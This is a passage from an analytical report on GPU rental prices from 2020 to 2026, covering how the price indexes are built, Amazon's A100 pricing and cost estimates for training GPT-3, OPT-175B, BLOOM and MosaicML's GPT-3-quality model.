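The same rental prices can produce different index values, depending on how the index weights providers and which ones it includes. Suppose nine neoclouds charge $3.00 an hour for an H100 and one hyperscaler charges $11.06, which is Google's price. The median is $3.00 and the unweighted average is $3.81. Counting the hyperscaler twice raises the average to $4.47, and excluding it lowers the average to $3.00.

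SemiAnalysis publishes hourly price indexes for the A100, H100 and B200 (a newer NVIDIA chip). Each index is a weighted average that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces and includes at most one price per provider each hour. The firm prefers prices that move with the market over fixed list prices. That may be why its H100 index was $2.80 in March 2026, even though some hyperscalers list the chip at several times that price.

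For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in surveys of contract prices. The A100 index uses only prices collected from the market, so it probably reflects long private contracts less well. Even the H100 index can fail to reflect a change in contract prices. Between December 2025 and March 2026 it fell from $2.81 to $2.80, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose 36 percent, from about $1.73 to $2.35.

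A developer who signs yearly contracts would do better with the separate one-year H100 index that SemiAnalysis introduced in *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis bases the index on a survey of neoclouds and their customers, which it checks against actual transactions, including some it helped arrange.

Silicon Data lists its A100 and H100 rental indexes, both under the label "Neocloud & Hyperscaler", on the page for its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which tracks what AI companies charge for using their models. Anyone quoting a Silicon Data figure should therefore check which of the two kinds of provider it covers. According to its partner dxFeed, Silicon Data updates these indexes daily from standardized transaction data.

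Ornn, another data company, leaves out advertised prices. The exchange operator ICE, which plans to offer futures contracts on Ornn's index, describes it as the first for computing to use only "printed transactions", meaning rentals that took place. This avoids list prices that nobody pays, but the index can be volatile. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that Ornn's H100 price reached $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up 22 percent from $2.69 a month before.

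CF Benchmarks, a London company that produces reference prices for financial contracts, set out almost the opposite design in its draft methodology for the *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index*, dated July 2026. The index uses advertised on-demand prices from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces and no hyperscalers. It covers only the price of a single H100, the product least like a training cluster. Every listing counts equally, so a provider with many listings has more influence, up to a limit of 25 percent. If a provider's average price moves by more than 33 percent between readings, the index drops that provider until its price is back within 30 percent of the median. This filters out typing errors, but it would also exclude a company that really raised its price by 40 percent, at least until the others caught up.

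The index publishers have their own interests in this market. According to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, Ornn and Silicon Data both operate GPU marketplaces. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent. This work gives the publishers data that outsiders lack, but their interest in the market is a reason to compare more than one index.

### Two prices for October 2026

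EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised on-demand price for that week was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. For a run of a million H100-hours, cost estimates based on these two prices would differ by $790,000.

The article doesn't name the publisher of either figure. The $2.74 is probably Ornn's, since Ornn's index also uses only completed rentals. EconoTimes reports that the index was 4.6 percent higher than 30 days earlier, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September. If this is Ornn's index, it had fallen by a fifth by then, nine days after the $3.28 reading, which is possible given how far it had moved in August. The $3.53 could come from any of several trackers of advertised prices.

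One would expect a gap in this direction, because the transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers tend to get discounts. The median of advertised prices counts a provider with ten customers about as much as one with ten thousand, and it includes listings whether or not anyone rents at those prices. The two figures also cover slightly different periods, and the median was still preliminary. For a training run on hundreds of GPUs, the transaction price is probably closer, though it may still include many much smaller rentals.

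### Matching the price to the question

People who ask what a model cost may be asking any of at least three questions, and each needs a different price. In every case, the price must be for the right chip in a cluster large enough for the run, converted to a rate per GPU-hour.

An estimate of what the training cost at the time should use prices from around the start of the run, preferably from an archived copy of the provider's price list. The indexes are little help for early models trained on A100s, because even SemiAnalysis' private series begin only in 2023. The estimate is best given as a range from the cost at the reserved price to the cost at the on-demand price, since a customer at the time could have paid either.

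Estimating what a newcomer would pay now requires a current quote for the whole cluster and confirmation that the GPUs are available. Old prices and discounts for long-standing customers are irrelevant, and an index is only a starting point. If the provider insists on a one-year contract, the estimate should include the cost of any months left after training that the newcomer has no use for.

The rule from Cottier and colleagues is meant to estimate what the developer probably paid. Any public evidence about the actual contract, such as the provider's name or the date the cluster came into service, should override it. If the developer owned its chips, even the three-year price is likely too high, as the gap between the study's rental and purchase-price estimates suggests.

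## A100 rental prices from 2020 to 2026

For most of this period, the price of renting an A100 depended more on the type of contract than on the date. Amazon first rented out A100s in November 2020, at $4.10 an hour per GPU, and was still charging that in May 2025. It cut the price by a third that June, to $2.74, and was charging the same in July 2026. But a customer who signed up for three years in November 2020 paid $1.45.

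Amazon's prices are the easiest to follow over this period because it has rented out the same machine throughout. Its cloud division, AWS, announced the P4d, a server with eight A100s, on 2 November 2020 (AWS, 2020). TechRadar's *AWS unveils new Nvidia-powered GPU cloud instances* gives the server's total GPU memory as 320 GB, so each A100 has 40 GB. A related server, the P4de, uses the 80 GB version. The launch prices below come from ServeTheHome's *AWS EC2 P4d Scales to 4000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with UltraClusters*, and the 2025 price cut comes from AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025).

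For 2026, Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists the on-demand and long-term rates, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the rates for short reservations. RunsOn's *p4d EC2 instance family* tracks the spot price. The last row is an index from Silicon Data that covers many providers. All the Amazon figures are server prices divided by eight.

| Date | Provider | Memory | Contract | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
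|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2020 | Amazon | 40 GB | On-demand | $4.10 | ServeTheHome |
| Nov 2020 | Amazon | 40 GB | One-year | $2.40 | ServeTheHome |
| Nov 2020 | Amazon | 40 GB | Three-year | $1.45 | ServeTheHome |
| 31 May 2025 | Amazon | 40 GB | On-demand | $4.10 | calculated |
| 1 June 2025 | Amazon | 40 GB | On-demand | $2.74 | calculated |
| May 2026 | Amazon, cheapest region | 40 GB | Spot | $0.56 | RunsOn |
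| July 2026 | Amazon | 40 GB | On-demand | $2.74 | Holori |
| July 2026 | Amazon | 40 GB | One-year, this server type only | $1.74 | Holori |
| July 2026 | Amazon | 40 GB | One-year, any server type | $2.09 | Holori |
| July 2026 | Amazon | 40 GB | Three-year, any server type | $1.87 | Holori |
| July 2026 | Amazon | 40 GB | Short reservation, paid up front | $1.48 | AWS |
| July 2026 | Amazon | 80 GB | Short reservation, paid up front | $2.21 | AWS |
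| 21 Nov 2026 | Neoclouds and hyperscalers | not specified | Index | $1.64 | Silicon Data |

The two calculated rows rely on Amazon's announcement of a 33 percent cut from its on-demand prices of 31 May 2025. In July 2026 the server cost $21.9576 an hour. Dividing that by 0.67 gives $32.77, which matches the launch price to the cent. The price could have changed and returned to the same level between launch and that date, but this is unlikely.

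In July 2026 Amazon charged 50 percent more for a short reservation of an 80 GB A100 than of a 40 GB A100, although both have the same peak speed. Meta trained LLaMA on 80 GB A100s, so a 40 GB price would probably understate the cost of renting chips for that run.

Short reservations are also oddly cheap. A customer who reserved 40 GB A100s for a few weeks in July 2026 paid $1.48 per hour, which was less than the one-year rate and almost exactly the three-year price of 2020. Amazon calls these reservations Capacity Blocks. According to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, they last from a day to several weeks, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead. Amazon regularly revises their rates to follow supply and demand, but doesn't do this with its on-demand price. A training run also needs a fixed number of machines for a fixed period, so the Capacity Block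 rate is probably the best of Amazon's prices for estimating the cost of a new run.

The spot price of $0.56 is much less useful. It applied in the cheapest of 13 regions, where it was about a fifth of the on-demand price. It is also hard to keep a large training run going on spot servers, which can be withdrawn at short notice.

### Why the list price stood still

SemiAnalysis explains that providers generally set a fixed on-demand price and let the share of machines in use go up and down. A provider eventually lowers the price if too many machines stand idle, and eventually raises it if all of them are rented. One provider's on-demand price therefore stays flat for long periods and then changes suddenly. Amazon's price stayed at $4.10 for four and a half years, which is long even for this kind of pricing.

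This makes the list price a poor record of shortages. In 2023 and 2024, GPUs were scarce enough that server makers could raise their margins sharply, yet Amazon's A100 price was the same at the end of that period as at the start. Customers would have noticed the shortage through longer waits for machines.

The list price was also far above cost. ServeTheHome judged at launch that buying a comparable server and housing it in a data center would cost about as much as renting from Amazon for a year at the one-year rate of $19.22 an hour, or about $168,000. A customer paying the on-demand price all year would have spent $287,000. Even the three-year contract, which had the lowest hourly rate, came to $304,000, nearly twice the estimated cost of the equipment and its housing. This was a rough judgment that left out Amazon's software, but it suggests that competitors could have charged much less.

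Neoclouds charged less than hyperscalers. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, described four large neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) and a couple of dozen smaller ones. They noted that hyperscalers can raise money more cheaply than any of these companies, so the cost of capital can't explain hyperscalers' higher prices. They argued instead that hyperscalers are used to high margins on the rest of their cloud business and price GPUs accordingly, "much higher than reasonable for AI cloud purposes". Even Microsoft, a hyperscaler, was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs rented from neoclouds.

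Some investment firms built clusters for the companies they had invested in. They offered 512 or 1,024 GPUs for short periods, at well below neocloud rates, in exchange for shares. Hourly prices therefore leave out part of what these startups paid for computing.

### The fall to 2025

The best public record of rental prices between 2023 and 2025 is for the H100. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.91 by the end of 2024 and $2.80 in November 2025, a drop of 58 percent in about two years.

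Prices for most large customers fell less. The middle half of one-year H100 contracts were priced at $2.65 to $3.30 in late 2023 and $1.45 to $2.00 in November 2025, a drop of 42 percent at the midpoint. The composite fell from more than twice the contract price to about 1.6 times it. The composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, so much of its steeper fall probably came from hyperscalers cutting their list prices toward what other providers already charged.

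Cheap H100s put pressure on A100 prices because the two chips do the same job. When Databricks moved the training of MPT-30B from A100s to H100s, each H100 processed text 2.44 times as fast as an A100. Dividing the hourly price of an H100 by 2.44 therefore gives a rough price for the same work as one A100-hour. That price was $2.71 in late 2023 and $1.37 by the spring of 2025, when the composite H100 price was $3.34. Amazon still listed the A100 at $4.10 an hour, three times as much for the same training.

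From 1 June 2025, Amazon cut the on-demand price of both A100 servers by 33 percent, the H100 by 44 percent and one version of the H200 by 25 percent. Customers who committed to A100s for one or three years got between 25 and 31 percent off, depending on the plan. The H100 composite fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July, and Amazon's cut may account for a good part of the drop.

AWS said the reduction passed on savings from its growing scale, in a post that began by calling GPUs scarce. Prices don't usually fall by a third during a shortage, so competition seems the better explanation, at least for the A100. In the same announcement, AWS offered large amounts of on-demand A100 capacity in five regions, including London, Seoul and northern Virginia. It would have had little reason to advertise that capacity if demand for its A100s had exceeded supply.

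### The rebound of 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In 2025 most people in the market had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper, because NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, was arriving in volume and could do the same work for much less.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to several changes within a few months. People were using AI far more, especially agents, which generate a lot of text as they work through long tasks, but also image and video generators. Companies were renting GPUs to run open models themselves. Server memory chips had become four to five times as expensive as a year before, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers, which limited supply as demand grew. The large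 AI companies also renewed their H100 contracts, so those chips didn't become available to other renters.

When H100s are scarce, some customers look for A100s instead, and there is decent evidence that this happened in 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that between 1 March and 1 September 2026, providers' listed on-demand A100 capacity grew by 13 percent and the share rented rose from 74 to 90 percent. Customers were therefore renting about 37 percent more of this capacity in September than in March. Ornn's A100 price index rose 20 percent over the same six months. Since prices rose while supply was growing, demand must have grown faster than supply.

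Listed capacity grew even though nobody is building new A100 clusters and several operators are retiring theirs. Ornn counts the chips that providers offer on demand, so an existing chip can enter the count when a long private contract ends.

It is less clear who the new customers are. Ornn's theory is that they are running open models. It calculates that an A100 in constant use produces a million tokens for $0.12 on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, against $0.27 on an H100. On Llama-2-70B, which uses all its parameters, the cost per million tokens is about the same, at $0.28 on the A100 and $0.26 on the H100. If Ornn's theory is right, the A100 is holding its price mainly because of demand for running models, not training them. The calculation is shaky, though, because the gpt-oss-120b figures for the two chips come from different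 software setups and the Llama figure for the A100 is an estimate. Ornn concedes that it hasn't shown that open models caused the rise. It also has an interest in GPUs keeping their value, since it runs a marketplace for them.

Amazon also raised its rates for short reservations twice, though its on-demand A100 price in July 2026 was no higher than a year earlier. The first increase, in January, was about 15 percent on the H200 servers for which ITPro gives figures. The second, reported by Converge Digest (2026), was about 20 percent and raised the 80 GB A100 from roughly $1.85 to $2.21 on 1 July. The 40 GB server wasn't on Converge Digest's list of new rates, so the extra demand may have been mostly for the larger memory.

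*Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), published on 23 October by the venture capital firm a16z, uses Ornn's data to show that every GPU model in the series, including the A100, cost more to rent than in January. Most of the increase came after April. Rental prices for the oldest chips haven't risen the most. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing Silicon Data, reports that the B200's rental price rose 28 percent between May and November, clearly more than the H100's or A100's.

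The discount for a long commitment has also shrunk. In 2020 Amazon's three-year price was 35 percent of its on-demand price. In August 2026 Ornn put the three-year price of an A100 at 84 percent of the one-month price and the five-year price at 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for a five-year H100 contract. Ornn's figures are analysts' valuations rather than binding prices, and a one-month contract is not quite the same as on-demand. If the valuations are roughly right, the usual rule of pricing a run at the three-year rate lowers the cost estimate much less for an A100 run in 2026 than for one in 2021.

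By the end of 2026 it was no longer obvious which way prices were heading. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the company's large committed capacity was gone until 2028. But on 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Silicon Data had the A100 at $1.64 and the H100 at $3.10 on 21 November. The A100 figure had moved by about 5 percent in a week, so the second decimal place shouldn't be given much weight.

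### Did prices fall as fast as people assume?

A common yardstick for falling rental prices is straight-line depreciation, which companies that own GPUs often use in their accounting. It writes off the same amount each year until the chip is worth nothing. If a GPU has a six-year life and rents for $3.00 an hour at the start, its rental price would be expected to fall by 50 cents a year.

Sternstein compared Ornn's prices with such a line and found that in October 2026 every GPU's price was above it, by between 9 and 143 percent. But A100 and H100 prices had been below the line for longer than they had been above it. Sternstein thinks it isn't entirely fair to judge the two GPUs by this, since the market changed so much in April. That seems too generous, because anyone who bought A100s to rent out had to stay in business through years of low prices to benefit from the high prices of 2026,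 and some of those who borrowed to buy them may not have managed it.

The result also depends on when the line starts and which price is used. A six-year line starting at the A100's announcement in May 2020 would have reached zero in May 2026, so any price would now be above it. A line starting at Amazon's on-demand price of $4.10 in November 2020 would have fallen to $0.97 by June 2025, when Amazon cut its price to $2.74, so Amazon's price had never been below the line.

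Forecasters of training costs often assume that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, for example halving in price every two and a half years. The table shows how long each price would take to halve at the rate it actually fell. The contract figures use the midpoint of the range.

| Price | Period | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon A100, on-demand | Nov 2020 to July 2026 | 10 years |
| H100 composite | late 2023 to Nov 2025 | 1.7 years |
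| H100, one-year contract | late 2023 to Nov 2025 | 2.7 years |
| H100, one-year contract | late 2023 to March 2026 | 7.2 years |

H100 contract prices in November 2025 were roughly consistent with the assumption, but four months later the halving time calculated from the same series was nearly three times as long.

Those figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 24 percent between November 2020 and June 2025, so Amazon's price after the cut was $2.21 in 2020 dollars, a real fall of 46 percent instead of 33 percent. That is somewhat closer to the assumed halving every two and a half years, but at that rate the price would have fallen to $1.15 by then.

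The assumption can fairly be read as applying to the cost of a fixed amount of work on the best hardware available at the time, which is supposed to fall with each new generation. Amazon, for example, advertised the P4d in 2020 as cutting the cost of training by up to 60 percent. Measured this way, the decline is faster than for the A100 alone. At Silicon Data's $3.10 for an H100-hour, and with the 2.44 ratio from MPT-30B, the work of one A100-hour cost about $1.27 in November 2026. That gives a halving time of about 3.5 years from Amazon's on-demand price six years earlier, or about 6.5 years from its one-year price of $2.40. Both are longer than two and a half years, although Blackwell chips might do better than the H100, and an index that mixes neoclouds and hyperscalers isn't strictly comparable with either Amazon price.

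By the same calculation, training on A100s at $1.64 an hour cost about 29 percent more than the same training on H100s. Anyone starting a run in late 2026 with a free choice of chips should probably not have chosen A100s at that price. At Amazon's short-reservation rates, the H100 cost $2.13 per A100-hour of work, slightly less than the 80 GB A100 but much more than the 40 GB one.

The record doesn't support a steady decline in rental prices. Better chips lower the cost of computing over time, but rental prices also depend on current demand, which had the larger effect in 2026. A forecast that applied the usual 24 percent annual fall to the A100's January 2026 price would have had the direction wrong through at least October.

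## Estimates for GPT-3 and its replications

Li made his $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 in June 2020, less than a week after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. He divided 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by a V100 speed of 28 TFLOP/s, which gives about 3.1 million V100-hours, and priced them at $1.50 each.

Li calculated the 28 TFLOP/s from the V100's specifications rather than from a measurement. He explained in a footnote that he doubled the chip's 32-bit peak of 14 TFLOP/s to account for 16-bit numbers. He gave the peak of the chip's Tensor Cores as 112 TFLOP/s, but he didn't expect them to make training eight times as fast as it was with 32-bit numbers. In practice, he wrote, switching to 16-bit training usually made image models train a bit less than twice as fast and language models up to four times as fast. If he had assumed a fourfold speedup, his estimate would have been $2.3 million.

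Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) reported in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that OpenAI had measured 24.6 TFLOP/s per V100, which is close to Li's assumption. They also reported that the run took 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s. That is 3.55 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at Li's price. Their table lists the V100's peak as 125 TFLOP/s, so OpenAI's utilization was about 20 percent.

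The 3.55 million GPU-hours were probably calculated rather than logged. Patterson and colleagues didn't include the length of the run among the figures OpenAI had measured for GPT-3. Dividing the total operations by the speed of 10,000 chips gives 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours, which leaves no time for stoppages. They also didn't say whether the 24.6 TFLOP/s included recomputed operations. If it did, the run took about a third more GPU-hours.

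Using the peak speed without adjusting for utilization gives a much worse estimate. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on a tool for tracking the energy used in training, divided the same 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by 130 TFLOP/s, the Tensor Core peak of the fastest V100, and got 27,956 GPU-days, or about 671,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost $1.0 million, less than a fifth of the cost at the measured speed. The paper's energy estimate of 189 megawatt-hours was too low for the same reason. The figure in Patterson and colleagues' table is 1,287.

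Other writers have treated 28 TFLOP/s as a property of the chip. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, gives it as the V100's throughput for 16-bit numbers and calculates that GPT-3 took 311 hours, or 13 days, on 10,000 V100s. This is close to 14.8 days only because 28 TFLOP/s happens to be near the speed that OpenAI achieved. A reader who took 28 TFLOP/s as the peak and applied 40 percent utilization would estimate a cost of $11.7 million.

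The price in the estimate is harder to defend than the speed. Li described $1.50 an hour as the lowest three-year reserved price he could find. At that price, a customer could have trained GPT-3 for $4.6 million by running 118 V100s for the full three years. To finish in two weeks, as OpenAI did, the customer would have had to reserve 10,000 V100s for three years, a commitment of $394 million. The $4.6 million therefore values the chip time at a bulk rate that a customer who needed the chips for only two weeks couldn't have gotten.

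### The same run on A100s

Repeating GPT-3's training would take about 835,000 A100-hours, according to the projection by Narayanan and colleagues described earlier. At Amazon's prices of November 2020, that would cost $1.2 million on a three-year contract, $2.0 million on a one-year contract and $3.4 million on demand. At Silicon Data's index price of $1.64 an hour in November 2026, it would cost $1.4 million. The 2020 figures are probably slightly low, because Amazon's prices are for the 40 GB A100 and the projection is for the 80 GB version.

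The run needs about 4.3 times fewer hours on A100s than OpenAI's V100 figures imply. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from higher utilization (34 percent instead of 20), and much of that gain comes from software. Narayanan and colleagues found that combining several small operations into one, so that the chip moves less data, raised the speed for GPT-3 from 113 to 135 TFLOP/s. Without this technique, the run would need about 19 percent more hours, adding about $235,000 at the three-year price.

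In the same paper, the projected training time for GPT-3 is 84 days on 384 A100s and 23 days on 1,536, or about 774,000 and 848,000 A100-hours. Training on the larger cluster would take just over a quarter of the time but cost about 10 percent more, because each chip runs a little slower there.

The number of hours has fallen since 2021 as software has improved. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training system, projects a training time of 1.75 days for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, at an MFU of 55.2 percent. At the paper's throughput of 1.98 million tokens per second, that is enough time to train on 300 billion tokens, as in GPT-3. The throughput and MFU together imply GPUs with about the same peak speed as the A100. The total is 516,000 GPU-hours, or about $850,000 at the November 2026 price.

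On the same cluster, ByteDance's system was 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, the software Narayanan and colleagues worked on. Megatron-LM would therefore have needed about 690,000 hours, already fewer than the 835,000 projected in 2021. All these figures are extrapolated from the speed of training steps, so a real run would take longer.

### 1,024 A100s and 3,640 petaflop/s-days

Narayanan and colleagues projected in 2021 that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s would take 34 days. Some people misread this as a description of how OpenAI trained the model. The paper's wording invites the mistake: they introduced GPT-3 as an example, noted that it was trained on 300 billion tokens, and went straight on to the time "required to train this model" on 1,024 A100s. Later in the paper, they wrote that the actual GPT-3 was trained on roughly 10,000 GPUs.

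The dates also rule out A100s, since NVIDIA announced the chip in May 2020, the same month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all the models in that paper on V100s in a cluster provided by Microsoft. A price for 835,000 A100-hours is therefore an estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run on a better chip, not of what OpenAI paid. At similar hourly prices, that estimate is less than a quarter of the cost on V100s.

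GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days is an amount of computation, so it is also a mistake to read it as 3,640 chips. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the same total as 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which 10 chips or 10,000 could perform. Le Scao and colleagues' slightly higher figure of 3,646 comes from rounding the parameters up to 175 billion.

Converting GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute into chip time requires the speed each chip achieves. A V100 achieving 24.6 TFLOP/s takes about 41 days to do one petaflop/s-day of work, so the whole run takes about 148,000 V100-days, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. An A100 achieving 105 TFLOP/s takes 9.5 days per petaflop/s-day, so the run takes about 34 days on 1,024 chips. Mistaking petaflop/s-days for V100-days would give a cost of $131,000, which is too low by a factor of about 41.

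### OPT-175B and Meta's log

Meta's OPT-175B is the closest thing to a real test of the A100 projection. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance, copied most of its design and planned to train on 300 billion tokens. They used 992 A100s with 80 GB of memory. OPT-175B performed somewhat worse than GPT-3. Without examples of the task, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three, and it fell further behind on average when both models were given examples.

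Cottier and colleagues took the training time of 793.5 hours and the cluster cost of $2,500 an hour from Meta's training log. Multiplying them gives $1.98 million. Across 992 GPUs, this is about 787,000 A100-hours at $2.52 each. This A100-hour total is within 6 percent of the 835,000 projected for GPT-3 a year earlier and close to the 809,472 that Touvron and colleagues calculated by assuming 34 days of training.

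Venigalla and Li mention 1,024 GPUs when discussing the same log. If the $2,500 an hour covered all of them, the price was $2.44 per GPU-hour. The total cost is the same whichever GPU count is right, because the log lists a price for the whole cluster.

The estimate in Cottier and colleagues' own data was $1.5 million, or $1.91 per A100-hour for 787,000 hours, which is about 25 percent too low. They suggested that the cluster may have cost more than expected for its number of GPUs, or that the approximate figure in the log was too high. Since the hours are known, the comparison mainly tests the choice of price. An error of 25 percent is good for a method that usually relies on guesses for both the hours and the price. But the $2,500 figure is a round number from an engineers' log rather than an invoice. The price of $2.52 per A100-hour is also within 5 percent of the one-year price that Amazon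 had announced in 2020, so assuming a different standard contract would have given a closer estimate.

A bigger problem with treating $1.98 million as the true cost is that the 793.5 hours are 33 days, but Zhang and colleagues described hardware failures over two months. The failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team swapped out more than 100 servers. During a manual restart, the run stopped while engineers tested the machines. The team also went back to earlier saved copies of the model several times when training became unstable, and repeated some of the work.

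The logged hours therefore probably leave out a lot of time when the GPUs were reserved but not making progress. The training speed is further evidence of this. Training on 300 billion tokens in 787,000 A100-hours requires an average of 111 TFLOP/s per GPU, an effective utilization of 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues reported reaching up to 147 TFLOP/s. If that figure included full recomputation, the useful speed was at most 110 TFLOP/s, and the 793.5 hours would leave no time for stoppages.

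If Meta held all 992 GPUs for 60 days, it used 1.43 million A100-hours, which cost $3.6 million at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster. The effective utilization would be 20 percent, and the $1.5 million estimate would be less than half the real cost. The $3.6 million is an upper limit, since Meta may have used the cluster for other work during long interruptions. Still, a customer renting a cluster for a similar run should budget for the full two months.

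### BLOOM and its grant

The BLOOM run went more smoothly. According to the project's main report, *BLOOM* (2022), one or two GPUs failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically and the team saved a copy of the model every three hours. The longest interruptions lasted 5 to 10 hours.

Sources differ on how many A100-hours the run took. The planning paper by Le Scao and colleagues gives a budget of 1,161,216, as described earlier. Cottier and colleagues reported 1,161,261 as the hours used, which looks like the budget with two digits swapped. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) gives 1,082,990 hours over 118 days, 7 percent below the budget. This is the figure to use because it describes the finished run. It is also close to the 1,089,670 hours that 384 GPUs would take running for the paper's full 118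 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, so it needed 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP. Over 1,082,990 A100-hours, this works out to 99 TFLOP/s per GPU, just under the 100 the team had planned for. The effective utilization was 32 percent.

Cottier and colleagues gave BLOOM's speed as 150 TFLOP/s and called this 48 percent model FLOP utilization, but it must be hardware utilization, because Le Scao and colleagues explained that the speeds their software reported included recomputed operations. Dividing BLOOM's 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP by 150 TFLOP/s would give 717,000 A100-hours, a third too few.

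The team had planned to train on its 341 billion tokens of text once. During the run, new research showed that large models benefit from more data than developers had been giving them, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. The addition took about 74,000 A100-hours, so an estimate based on the original plan would have missed 7 percent of the run.

The cost comparison for BLOOM is weaker than the one for OPT. Cottier and colleagues estimated a rental cost of $1.99 million, or $1.71 per A100-hour with the hours they used. Correcting the hours to 1,082,990 lowers the estimate to $1.86 million. Nobody published a bill to compare this with, because BLOOM trained on a public supercomputer. The project's computing grant was worth €3 million, according to its description, and the final run used 37.24 percent of the project's energy. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the run used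 the same share of the money, which gave them $1.2 million.

That is $1.11 per A100-hour, less than any of Amazon's rates for a three-year commitment. The figure could be right, since a public supercomputer doesn't have to earn a cloud company's margin. But it depends on how the French agencies valued their own machine, and on whether the grant covered everything the project did. Splitting the money by energy use is reasonable if the experiments ran on similar chips, but some of the earlier work may have run on older ones.

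BLOOM's page on Hugging Face lists the cost of the whole project, including experiments, as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. Taking 37.24 percent of that for the final run gives $0.7 million to $1.9 million. The corrected rental estimate is at the top of this range, and the grant figure is near the middle. Renting the same chips would plausibly have cost about $1.9 million, but the grant figure is better evidence of what the French public paid for the computing.

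### GPT-3 quality for $450,000

In September 2022, MosaicML, a company that sold software for training models, announced that it could train a model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000. In a poll that Venigalla and Li had run on Twitter and LinkedIn, about 60 percent of respondents thought it would cost more than $1 million.

The model would have 30 billion parameters instead of 175 billion and train on 610 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Training it would take 1.10 × 10^23 FLOP, 65 percent less than GPT-3. The idea came from the Chinchilla paper, published that year, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. The paper includes a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from its parameters and training tokens. Venigalla and Li used the formula to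 estimate a loss of 2.078 for GPT-3 and 2.071 for the smaller model.

At the 40 percent MFU that MosaicML regularly saw on its A100s, training the smaller model would take about 244,000 A100-hours, or 40 days on 256 GPUs. A total of $450,000 would then work out to $1.84 per A100-hour. At $2 an hour, the same budget would buy 225,000 A100-hours, and training would require an MFU of 43 percent. Both combinations of price and MFU are believable for 2022.

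The $450,000 is about a twelfth of the $5.3 million for GPT-3 on V100s, but the new recipe accounts for only part of the difference. With MosaicML's chips, utilization and price, GPT-3's original recipe would have cost about $1.3 million. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Change | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| Higher peak speed, V100 to A100 | divides it by 2.5 |
| Utilization of 40% instead of 20% | divides it by 2.0 |
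| Hourly price of $1.84 instead of $1.50 | multiplies it by 1.2 |
| Smaller model, more text | divides it by 2.9 |

The hourly price went up, so none of the saving came from cheaper rental. The better chip and software together saved more than the training recipe did. Comparing $4.6 million with $450,000 therefore overstates the improvement in training methods, because the recipe reduced the cost by a factor of less than three, out of a total factor of 10.

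It is less clear whether the smaller model would have matched GPT-3. Venigalla and Li wrote that its final quality was "still a projection" and that they were training it to completion and would report back. MosaicML doesn't seem to have published a result for that exact recipe. MPT-30B, the 30-billion-parameter model it released the next year, was trained on 1.05 trillion tokens, 72 percent more than planned for the earlier model, so its quality doesn't show how good the earlier model would have been.

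The formula can't reliably rank the two models either. With the rounded constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, the predicted loss is 2.002 for GPT-3 and 2.007 for the smaller model, which reverses their order. The gap is tiny in both versions, so one can conclude only that the predicted losses are about the same. Two models with the same loss can also differ on particular tasks, especially if their training text differs.

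Venigalla and Li also pointed to a 20-billion-parameter model from Amazon's Alexa team that had beaten GPT-3. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because that model had a different design and training task. Their projection was probably about right, since later small models trained on more text did very well. However, $450,000 was the price of reaching a predicted loss, not of a finished model tested against GPT-3.

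### Replication costs as they looked in 2022

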